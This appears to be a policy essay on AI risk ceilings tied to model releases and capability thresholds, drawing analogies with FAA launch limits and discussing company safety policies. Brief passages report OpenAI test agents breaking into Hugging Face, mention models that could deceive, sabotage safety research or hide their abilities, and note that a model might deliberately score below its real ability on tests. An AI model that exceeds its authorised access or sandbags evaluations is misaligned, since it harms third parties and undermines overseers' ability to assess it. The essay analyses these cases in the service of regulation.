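Outsiders can only estimate how many operations went into a training run, but anyone can see when a company releases a model. A regulator could therefore limit the risk from each release. Many safety rules already limit the risk from each event. The US rules for commercial rocket launches do this, so the total risk per year can rise as launches become more frequent.

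### One in 10,000 per launch

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches by American companies. Under the current regulation, eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, a company may launch only if the expected number of deaths and serious injuries among the public is at most 0.0001, or one in 10,000. A spacecraft's return from orbit has a separate limit of the same size. Neither limit depends on how many other rockets fly that year.

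The yearly total therefore depends on the number of flights. AVweb's *FAA Sets New Record For Commercial Launch Licenses* gives 14 licensed operations for 2015 and 148 for fiscal year 2024. The FAA (2026) counts 64 for 2021 and 204 for 2025 (195 launches and nine re-entries). The table applies today's limit to every year.

| Year | Launches and re-entries | Permitted casualties per year | Average wait for one casualty at the limit |
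|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 14 | 0.0014 | 714 years |
| 2021 | 64 | 0.0064 | 156 years |
| 2024 | 148 | 0.0148 | 68 years |
| 2025 | 204 | 0.0204 | 49 years |
| 2036, FAA forecast | 282 to 507 | 0.028 to 0.051 | 35 to 20 years |

The permitted total grew almost fifteenfold in ten years because companies flew more often. The Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, expects 10,000 launches and re-entries a year by 2035, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sean Duffy Unveils 5 FAA Rules to Streamline Space Licensing*. At that rate, the same limit would permit one casualty a year. The total can also shrink without anyone deciding to lower it. SatNews' *FAA Licensed Launches Decline in FY2026 as Bottlenecks Drive High-Density Satellite Design* (2026) reports that licensed launches fell in fiscal 2026, which presumably reduced the total.

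The real risk may be well below the limit, but the safety record is only weak evidence of that. The FAA reports no deaths or injuries among the public in more than 1,170 launches and re-entries. If every one of them had carried the maximum risk allowed today, the expected number of casualties would be only about 0.12, so a record with no casualties would still have been likely.

The FAA has considered limiting the total risk from rocket launches each year. The *Launch and Reentry License Requirements Improvement Aerospace Rulemaking Committee Recommendation Report* (2026) describes the idea, which the agency put to a committee of industry and government members. The whole industry would share an annual risk budget, and each mission's limit would depend on the rocket's capability, such as the mass it can carry to orbit. The members did not unanimously agree on any approach. The report instead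 recommends that the FAA consider higher limits, partly because the agency now makes companies count the risk to ships far from the launch site but has not raised the limit to allow for it.

A casualty limit of one in 10,000 can become looser or stricter without the number changing, if the rules change what companies have to count. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, none of the five rules that the department proposed in October 2026 changes the limit, but one would let companies calculating the danger from a distant blast leave out places where people might be but currently aren't. AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* describes three later proposals, about aborting flights and about spacecraft that break apart on re-entry, and a broader overhaul planned for 2027.

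The total risk allowed also depends on what counts as one event. In 2016 the FAA gave launch and re-entry separate risk limits. A mission that goes into orbit and comes back is now allowed a total of 0.0002, while a suborbital flight is allowed only 0.0001 for its ascent and descent combined. Larger rockets reduce the total risk allowed for a given amount of cargo. SpaceX designed Starship to carry about 150 tonnes to low orbit, roughly eight times as much as the older Atlas V. Eight Atlas V launches are allowed a total of 0.0008, but one Starship launch with the same cargo is allowed only 0.0001.

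A growing total is easier to tolerate for rockets than for AI. Eight licensed operations in fiscal 2025 ended in mishaps, and after a mishap the FAA can suspend flights until the company corrects the fault. People can also decide that satellites are worth 0.02 expected casualties a year and change their minds if someone gets hurt, but they could not do that after an AI catastrophe of the kind discussed here.

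### How often companies release models

Epoch AI combines many test results into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. No later model has led for much more than three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven*, the leading model has changed 17 times since an Anthropic model overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

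Most releases never take the lead, so the total number of releases is higher. The table shows OpenAI's GPT-5 series up to April 2026, with Epoch's release dates.

| Version | Release date | Days since the previous version | Other models in the version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | – | mini and nano (same day), Pro (7 October) |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 98 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 28 | Pro (same day) |
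| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 | Pro (same day), mini and nano (17 March) |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 | Pro (same day) |

Over eight and a half months, a regulator would count six OpenAI releases by version number, eight by date, or 14 by model. The steps between versions also varied widely. GPT-5.2 scored about four points higher than GPT-5.1 on Epoch's index, while GPT-5.1 scored slightly lower than GPT-5, though a difference that small could be noise.

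### A constant limit and a halving one

Suppose a regulator permits a hazard of 0.002 for each release. A company that makes five releases a year may add 0.01 to the cumulative hazard each year, and one that makes 20 may add 0.04. After ten years at the faster pace, the permitted total would be 0.40, or a 33 percent chance of catastrophe. The permitted total has no upper bound, and a company can raise it by releasing more often.

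If the limit halves at each release, the total hazard never exceeds 0.004, however many models come out. But the tenth release would be allowed a hazard of only 0.000004. OpenAI's eight release dates were 37 days apart on average, and at that pace the tenth release would come 11 months after the first, so the schedule would soon amount to a ban on releases.

The limit depends heavily on what counts as a release. The latest model in the table would face a limit of about 0.00006 if the regulator counted version numbers, and a limit 256 times stricter, 0.0000002, if it counted models. Counting only the models that take the lead on Epoch's index would avoid arguments over minor versions, but 17 halvings would still reduce an industry-wide limit of 0.002 to 0.000000015.

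Nobody could show that a model meets such limits, so assessors would have to rely on judgment. Rocket companies have similar trouble showing that they meet an FAA rule on rare but severe accidents. They can satisfy it with a record of reliability, but the agency's benchmark is 87,000 flights without a failure, which would take re-entry vehicles almost 10,000 years at 2025's rate of nine re-entries a year. For AI, it would take about 1,500 equally dangerous releases without a catastrophe to show from experience alone, with 95 percent confidence, that the hazard per release is below even 0.002.

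A slower decline makes the limits less sensitive to how releases are counted. If each limit is 5 percent lower than the one before and the total is still 0.004, the first release may carry a risk of 0.0002 and the tenth about 0.00013. Counting 14 releases instead of six then lowers the latest limit by only a third. However, the first limit is ten times stricter than under the halving schedule, at a time when the systems are probably least dangerous.

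### Splitting, bundling and waiting

A constant limit gives companies a reason to split their releases. An upgrade with a hazard of 0.003 exceeds a limit of 0.002, but the company can comply by releasing it as two upgrades of 0.0015 each.

A limit that halves with each release rewards companies for bundling improvements. Suppose a company has four improvements ready, each with a hazard of 0.0004. Released together, they total 0.0016, which is under the first limit of 0.002. Released one at a time, they face limits of 0.002, 0.001, 0.0005 and 0.00025, and the fourth exceeds its limit. The rule would push the company towards one large jump, although four small steps would give its staff and outside researchers more time to find problems. If one large jump is more dangerous than the four small steps combined, the halving limit increases the risk.

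A company can also save the risk limit for its next release by delaying that release, and its own researchers can work with the new model in the meantime. Or it can give the model to the public but call it something other than a release, such as an update, a preview or an experiment.

If each company has its own count, a new company starts with the full 0.002, and an established developer might set up a subsidiary to restart its count. A single count for the whole industry prevents this, but then a small release by one company lowers the limit for all the others. Each would want to release its next model before its rivals did. This seems to me the worse problem, because a rule meant to improve safety would encourage companies to race.

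### What counts as a release

Companies have argued over what counts as a release even when little more than a safety report depended on it. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, the document that describes a model's safety tests. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get a separate card. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, replied that such reports are voluntary but are the industry's main tool for transparency. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, thought GPT-4.1's better performance made a report more important.

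Epoch's scores give each side some support. GPT-4.1 scored 137.5, below the 141.4 of o3-mini, which OpenAI had released in January, so it was not at the frontier. However, it scored eight points higher than the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, a large gain for anyone who switched. A rule that counted only frontier models would let a company release any number of models just behind its best one, and those models could still help someone build a weapon.

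Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the question of when a model counts as released. Google released it to the public in March 2025 as an "experimental" model, without a model card, its equivalent of a system card. Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told TechCrunch that the company would publish one when the model became generally available. After criticism, Google published a short card in mid-April, and it made the model generally available in June. In August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking an international safety pledge. Google said that it had kept its commitments and that outside testers had examined the model. If a risk limit had applied only from general availability, the public could have used Gemini 2.5 Pro for about 12 weeks before the limit took effect.

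Even a release date can be ambiguous. Epoch lists two dates for OpenAI's o3, December 2024, when OpenAI announced it, and April 2025, when customers could use it. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o has the same name as the version OpenAI released that May.

California's SB 53, now in force, settles some of these questions. It requires a report when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", so it is unclear whether a release like GPT-5.1 would require a report. It defines deployment as making a model available to third parties, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Calling a model "experimental" would not exempt it if anyone could use it, though a company might argue that the public was evaluating it. The law also uses a compute threshold, and Epoch's speculative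 estimate for GPT-5, 6.6 × 10^25 operations, is below it.

The European Union uses a broader definition of a model. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a model includes everything its developer does to it after its main pre-training run starts. The six versions of GPT-5 would therefore count as one model if OpenAI built them all on one such run, and as six if it did a new run for each. If another company modifies a model using more than a third of the original training compute, the guidelines treat the result as that company's own model. These definitions determine who has to file which documents, and they work fairly well for that. They would matter far more if a risk limit halved with each new model, because they would then also determine how far the limit fell.

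### Danger before and after a release

A risk limit that applied only from a model's release would not cover harm the model does during earlier testing. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, as it explained in a technical report in August. METR, which investigated independently, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

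The gap would widen during a takeoff, when companies would have the most reason to use their best models internally. Suppose a company releases a model every 37 days during an 18-month takeoff, and most of the danger falls in the last three months. After 15 months it has made about 12 releases, and a limit that halves with each release has fallen from 0.002 to 0.0000005. The company can then release almost nothing, but the rule doesn't restrict how fast it improves its internal models. SB 53 covers internal use separately, by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of their risk assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

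Danger also continues after a release. If the limit of 0.002 covers only the first month, it leaves out the model's state hazard after that. The limit could instead cover the model's whole life, like the fixed allowance for each milestone. A model with a state hazard of 0.001 a year would then reach the limit in two years, and the company would have to withdraw it or make it safer.

A lifetime limit works only if the company can withdraw the model. A company cannot withdraw a model once it has published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, because other people keep their copies. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and several Chinese companies in Epoch's list routinely publish theirs. Before releasing such a model, assessors would have to estimate the hazard from every later use, including use by people who remove its safeguards.

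### Releases as checkpoints

Some dangers arise largely from a model's release. A criminal without access to a company's internal systems can misuse a model only after the company releases it or someone steals it. Releases are also public, and developers already prepare safety reports for many of them. A regulator could count releases without access to data centres or agreement on how fast algorithms improve.

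A limit for each release also gives the regulator a chance to block a model before customers can use it. The FAA's criteria apply before liftoff, when the company can still cancel the flight. A government could similarly require developers to show that a model meets its limit before release, when the model is finished and can be tested.

These advantages support using releases as checkpoints, but they don't require the limit to fall with each release. A government could set a total risk budget by some other measure and deduct each model's estimated hazard when the company asks to release it. The company would then gain nothing by splitting one upgrade into two releases or bundling four upgrades into one. To remove the reward for keeping a dangerous model in-house, the government would also have to count the hazard of internal use against the budget, starting when the company first runs the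 model.

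## Capability thresholds in company safety policies

Model releases are easy to count but a poor guide to danger. AI companies try to track danger more directly in their safety policies. A company names a dangerous capability, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon, tests its models for it, and promises stronger safeguards once a model has it. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, cite METR's count of twelve published policies, nine of which define such *capability thresholds* and eight of which set conditions for halting development.

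These policies require stronger safeguards as models become more capable, but none sets a declining risk ceiling. They aim to keep risk acceptable, and the companies rarely put a number on the risk they accept. A ceiling tied to capability would still need a definition of each capability threshold and a test for it. Crossing a threshold would then lower the limit on hazard, where the policies now require safeguards.

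*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* contrasts capability thresholds with *risk thresholds*, which state directly how much risk is too much. It recommends that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds because nobody can yet estimate risk reliably. A declining ceiling tied to capability needs both, because a capability threshold determines when the ceiling drops and a risk threshold sets its new level.

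### Claude Opus 4 and the third safety level

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Until May 2025 it released every model under ASL-2, which included training models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. ASL-3 adds protection against sophisticated non-state attackers.

Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 that month without having established that the model needed it. Its policy required ASL-3 if a model had reached the capability threshold or if the company had not yet shown that the model was far enough below it. Opus 4 did clearly better on the key tests than the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, so Anthropic could not rule out the need for ASL-3. The company made this decision itself and kept the option of removing the protections if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

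Anthropic added classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block a narrow range of weapons information. It also introduced more than 100 security controls. For example, two people must authorise access to the model's weights, and limits on outgoing data make such large files slow to copy. Anthropic did not estimate how much hazard these measures removed, which a regulator enforcing a numerical ceiling would need to know.

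### The end of the pledge to pause

Under its old policy, Anthropic had pledged to stop developing and deploying models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. It dropped the pledge in February 2026. The company argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. One executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

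Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. One is when it can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when all its competitors with such models can make such an argument and Anthropic has not matched their safeguards. It may also pause at other times.

The old pledge also had exceptions. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The second version broadened the exception to cases where another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

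They also report a justification for the change that is more relevant to risk ceilings. Declaring a threshold reached could have forced Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or to pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. Milder consequences weaken that incentive, but they also reduce what a declaration achieves. A declining ceiling has the same problem, because the further it drops at a milestone, the more a developer loses by admitting that the milestone has been reached.

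Anthropic's current policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The second concerns new kinds of weapons. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had reached the first but not the second. Under the policy, the company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

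The first threshold only requires Anthropic to keep the ASL-3 protections it had used since Opus 4, or better ones. For the second, it plans to extend equally strong protections to more uses and to tell policymakers about the most worrying routes to such weapons. It recommends that the whole industry adopt much stronger security at that point, but does not commit to doing so alone.

### OpenAI's move from High to Critical

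Anterola and colleagues reproduce the definitions of the two levels of hacking ability in OpenAI's framework. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a complete operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

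On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Like Anthropic with Opus 4, OpenAI acted as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. The safeguards included automated monitoring and a programme that reserved advanced capabilities for trusted users, according to Fortune (2026).

In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical threshold, and it paused internal work on the model where that work did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* classified Astra as OpenAI's first Critical model. OpenAI made both assessments itself. It began releasing the model on 3 September and restricted the full hacking capabilities to a small group of testers.

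The two declarations came less than seven months apart, so a ceiling tied to them would have dropped twice in a period when a ceiling that drops every January would have stayed the same.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Five days after the February release, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards to stop a High model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place.

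OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards apply only if a High model can also work on its own for long stretches, and it believed that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report it published with the model.

OpenAI therefore published the clarification together with the first model excused under it. Ambiguities often come to light only when somebody has to apply a clause, so the timing does not establish bad faith. But a law that holds a company to its own framework gives little protection if the company can decide what the framework means after training the model. The dispute resumed in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, when safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the company might already have crossed its own red lines.

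### Definitions that change as models approach them

Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to its policy, so outsiders can compare the dates with events at the company.

| Date | Change | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | Drops the promise to define tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | Less than two months before the first ASL-3 model |
| 14 May 2025 | Excludes more kinds of malicious insider from the threats that ASL-3 security must withstand | Eight days before Opus 4 |
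| 24 February 2026 | Replaces the lower of two thresholds for automated AI research with the higher one | Two weeks after Anthropic said the lower one was getting hard to rule out |
| 26 May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Two weeks before the system card for Claude Mythos 5 |
| 8 July 2026 | Requires that faster AI progress also seem likely to accelerate further | One week before the date by which METR thinks a crossing plausible |

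The May 2026 change shows how hard it can be to tell whether a new definition is looser. Under the February wording, a model reached the threshold if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing to make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The May wording requires a more capable model, one that can replace the expertise of one of a few hundred world-leading specialists for a team with millions of dollars, but the weapons need only be as destructive as COVID-19. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* notes that Anthropic calls the change a clarification.

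Two weeks later, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Mythos 5 that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed the threshold. The statement about uplift comes close to the February wording, but that wording also required the weapons to be far worse than COVID-19.

The thresholds for automated AI research have the longest history of revisions. In Anthropic's 2025 policy, the lower threshold was a model that could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher. In early February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but said that its assessments were becoming more subjective than it would like. When Anthropic rewrote the policy two weeks later, it removed this threshold and the requirement to show how it had dealt with the risk of such a model pursuing its own goals. The remaining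 threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

By July, Anthropic had split this into two possible routes. A model can reach the threshold by replacing all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost. Otherwise, four conditions must hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI.
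- That rate is also twice the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- Continuing the trend seems likely to produce even greater acceleration.

Each condition has a sensible purpose. The last one, for example, excludes cases where AI speeds up research but other factors slow it down by as much. But each condition also gives a company another reason to say that a threshold has not been met. If assessors are 80 percent sure of each of four independent conditions, they are only 41 percent sure that all four hold. Anthropic's conditions overlap, so the actual drop in confidence is smaller.

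The timing of the changes in the table is consistent with both gaming and honest learning, since people examine a definition most closely when a model is close to meeting it. Some changes make a threshold harder to reach, while others make it easier. The July wording counts expected progress, so Anthropic could declare this threshold reached earlier than the observed data would have allowed.

A regulator could keep the old definition in force alongside the new one for a year and lower the ceiling when a model meets either. This would remove most of the benefit of a convenient revision, but the regulator would sometimes have to enforce a definition that everyone agrees is bad.

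### Staying just below the line

A developer can also avoid a threshold by keeping its model slightly below it. No public evidence shows that an AI company has done this deliberately, but economists have measured the same behaviour among employers.

In France, many labour laws start to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees, including a requirement to set up a works council. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found that firms cluster just below 50 employees and that their number drops sharply at 50. They estimated that the rules cost firms about as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labour.

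Even this modest cost produced visible clustering. An AI developer whose risk ceiling fell by three quarters at a threshold would have a much stronger reason to stay below that threshold. It would probably have less control, though, because nobody can choose a model's abilities as precisely as an employer can stop at 49 employees.

A company can legitimately stay below a capability threshold by making its model safer. If it removes material about pathogens from the training data and the model really can't help make a weapon, the threshold has worked. The threshold fails when a model stays below it but the danger remains. For example, a company could spread dangerous abilities over two models that each pass the tests and then run them together. A model might also score below its real ability on the tests.

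### The cost of late recognition

Suppose a milestone should cut the monthly risk ceiling from 0.01 to 0.0025, but assessors declare it three months late. The rule then allows 0.0075 too much risk in each of those months, for a total of 0.0225, which is as much as the new ceiling would allow in nine months.

The extra hazard is the same whether AI progress is fast or slow, but it matters more when progress is fast because the next milestone comes sooner.

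| Months to the next milestone | Hazard permitted if declared on time | If declared three months late | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.030 | 0.0525 | 1.75 |
| 6 | 0.015 | 0.0375 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.0075 | 0.030 | 4 |

In the last row, the cut takes effect only when the next one is already due, so the ceiling is always one milestone behind.

A developer gains from this delay under a monthly ceiling. It would gain much less under a fixed allowance for each milestone, because three more months at the old level would not increase the total hazard it is allowed. It might even want to declare the next milestone early to get a new allowance.

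Delays of several months can happen, as Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said its AI progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the same figures, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view.

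In a share prospectus of 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it disclosed that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. If Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, the disclosure came almost four months late, and the delay would have permitted an extra hazard of 0.029 in the example above.

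Such delays are hard to avoid by waiting for better data. Test scores show faster progress only after researchers have finished the work that produced it, which is why Anthropic calls much of its evidence "lagging indicators". A forecast avoids this delay but is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them.

The declaration did not commit Anthropic to stop. The company's plans at this threshold include logging all critical AI development, using AI to search the logs for threats, and researching much stronger security. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it had already finished one measure in October, an automated method for finding ways around its safeguards. By 19 November it had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk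 inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news brief that cites the Financial Times.

### Treating doubt as a crossing

One remedy for late recognition is to lower the ceiling as soon as nobody can rule out that AI has reached the milestone. Anthropic did something similar with Opus 4. Under this rule, the Critical level would have applied to Astra on 7 August, 25 days before OpenAI applied it.

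How much the rule changes depends on how uncertain the measurement is. In November, METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The interval includes 2, so this evidence neither establishes nor rules out a doubling of the rate.

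If the uncertainty stays proportional to the estimate, a regulator could rule out a doubling only when the estimate was below about 1.4, and could prove one only when it was above about 2.5. The burden of proof can therefore matter more than the number in the definition.

A precautionary rule gives developers a reason to produce good evidence that a model is safe, since the lower ceiling applies until they do. But it lowers the ceiling for some models that don't need it, and the evidence may stay uncertain for years as AI approaches a milestone. It also increases the pressure to change the threshold's definition. Anthropic's old policy placed the burden of proof on the company, and Anthropic replaced its threshold for automated research soon after finding that burden hard to meet. Anthropic gave other reasons for the rewrite, but a regulator that adopted the rule would still need to control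 the wording.

### Outside judges

Letting someone other than the developer declare that a milestone has been reached removes the most obvious conflict of interest. METR's study of Anthropic is the closest example so far. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including scores for three models more capable than any the public had seen, and interviewed staff. They attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

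The study gave the public information missing from the company's own report, but METR had no power to declare the threshold reached. Anthropic invited METR, decided what it could publish, and redacted most of the evidence about AI's role that METR found most convincing, along with forecasts for future models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the details would harm the company commercially and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A government assessor could see such details without publishing them, though the public would then have to trust the assessor.

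Outside judges can also disagree about what a definition means. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from her colleagues' study and Anthropic's policy that the company already seemed to have crossed the threshold. In its system card for Mythos 5.2, published four days after the study, Anthropic stated that this model had not met it. The two statements are compatible, because Cotra's concerns the pace of progress across all of Anthropic's models and Anthropic's concerns a single model.

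A review also takes time. If the old ceiling stayed in force during an 11-week review, the rule in the earlier example would permit an extra hazard of 0.019. A regulator could lower the ceiling when the review begins and raise it again if the assessors rule out a crossing. Delay would then hurt the developer, which would have a reason to hand over its data quickly.

### A common threshold for every company

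Even an honest declaration that a model has reached a threshold means different things at different companies. Google DeepMind's threshold for hacking depends on how much harm a model would add, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, so OpenAI could rate a model High that doesn't reach Google DeepMind's threshold. Anthropic has no formal threshold for hacking. It said in its 2025 policy that the right one was not yet clear, and it dropped the subject from the February 2026 rewrite without setting one. An industry-wide ceiling based on these definitions could not fall consistently.

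Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum for all companies, measured by a shared procedure. Each company could still set itself a stricter threshold. For hacking and biological weapons, they would base the minimum on expected harm, which they calculate for each kind of attack as

number of attempts a year × chance of success × harm per success

The harm from AI is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it. For example, suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2 percent succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3 percent, the expected harm rises to $225 million, so the model adds $125 million.

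The proposal then multiplies the result by a factor for how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the company's servers, lower for restricted access, and can be above 1 for published weights. With a factor of 0.2 for access limited to trusted customers, the model in the example would add $25 million. A company could stay below the threshold by restricting access, without changing the model. This is reasonable for misuse by outsiders, but restricting access would not reduce the danger of a model that acts against its developer's wishes inside the company.

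The inputs are very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI added 1 percent to that, the extra harm could range from $1 billion to $10 billion a year. They describe their other inputs, such as success rates and release factors, as illustrative. For biological weapons, they conclude that there is too little evidence to set any number.

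Expected harm is also a poor measure for a ceiling on existential hazard. A thousand thefts of $1 million have the same expected cost as a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 trillion, but only the second could be a step towards an irreversible catastrophe. A regulator would still need to estimate separately how likely a capability makes such a catastrophe.

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues would choose a measure of AI progress, establish its normal trend and check whether a new model breaks that trend, instead of estimating harm. They say this approach already covers all three companies' definitions, which makes it the most promising candidate for a common milestone.

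The regulator would need to fix in advance the period used to calculate the normal rate of AI progress, so that a later acceleration does not raise the normal rate. Suppose AI progresses at its normal rate for three years and at twice that rate in the fourth. If the regulator then calculates the normal rate from all four years, it rises by a quarter, and progress would have to reach 2.5 times the original rate to count as a doubling.

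## Limits on how fast measured capability may rise

A regulator that can measure how fast AI is advancing could also limit that speed directly. Such a *speed limit* would set how capable AI systems may be by each date. For example, it might let the highest score on an index of AI capability rise by at most 15 points a year. This rule would restrict what developers build and affect hazard only indirectly.

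The risk ceiling that halves every January permits more hazard across the last milestones of a fast takeoff than of a slow one. A speed limit of one milestone a year would fix this by putting every developer on the slower path. The limit would not help with a takeoff that starts in year eight, when the yearly risk allowance is already close to zero.

On its own, a speed limit does not cap total hazard, and going slower adds state hazard. The case for a limit therefore depends on what people learn or build in the extra time.

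### Learning by scaling up and learning by waiting

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, base their case for such limits on learning alone. In their economic model, a firm decides in each period how far to raise the level of a technology, if at all, and can never lower it. The technology may be good or bad for society, and each rise in its level adds to the benefit or harm it does.

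Nobody knows at the start which kind it is, but people can learn more by scaling up or by waiting. A large deployment can show effects that a small one doesn't, though people may then learn that they have already gone too far. Some side effects take years to appear, so waiting can reveal them, but it also delays any benefits. The two can also interact, since a later finding may change how people interpret an earlier experiment.

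The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, and the regulator can't tell how much more. The firm also has a greater appetite for risk, because it captures an outsized share of the gains or escapes part of the harm. The regulator can use any mixture of taxes, subsidies and bans. It wants to guarantee society the best outcome it can, whatever the firm has learned and however much risk the firm likes.

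Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an *adaptive speed limit* gives this guarantee. For each date, the regulator sets a maximum level for the technology. The firm pays nothing at or below the maximum and may not exceed it. The regulator bases the maximum on what it would do if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. As it learns more, it decides whether to raise the next maximum and by how much.

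### Why the speed limit gives the best guarantee

No rule can guarantee more than the regulator's own best plan, because the firm might know nothing the regulator doesn't. The harder part of the proof shows that the speed limit never does worse than that plan. If the firm goes up to the maximum in every period, it carries out the plan exactly. If it stays below the maximum, it must have a reason to be careful, and a regulator with less appetite for risk would be at least as careful.

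Suppose that each unit of scale brings society a benefit of 1 if the technology is good and a harm of 3 if it is bad, and that the firm receives the whole benefit but bears only half the harm. If we ignore the value of waiting for more information, another unit benefits society on average only if the technology is more than 75 percent likely to be good, while the firm goes ahead at anything above 60 percent. A firm that puts the chance at 50 percent stops, and the regulator would agree. A firm that puts it at 70 percent continues when the regulator would want it to stop, and the maximum limits how far it gets. Because the firm's threshold is lower, it never stops when the regulator would want it to continue.

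A second theorem concerns whether the regulator will stick to its rule. Other rules can offer the same guarantee. They all have the same maximum and differ only in the payments below it. If one of them pays the firm to move up towards the maximum, the regulator would do better to cancel the payment partway through, because the firm would then stop sooner after bad news. If the technology has a finite number of levels, the speed limit is the only rule that gives the guarantee and that the regulator never wants to replace.

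Koh and Sanguanmoo's rule formally caps the level at each date, although they describe it as a cap on the rate of growth. If the maximum is 100 in the first year, 110 in the second and 120 in the third, a firm that stays at 100 for two years can jump by 20 in the third. A regulator worried about sudden jumps would need a second limit on how far a firm may rise from its current level.

### A quota that ignores the calendar

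An earlier model by the same economists, in *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), does not include time. The firm learns only by developing the technology further. The regulator gets the best guarantee by charging a fixed fee for taking part, leaving additional development untaxed, and setting a hard quota on the level the firm may reach. It charges the fee because, in this model, it also values the revenue.

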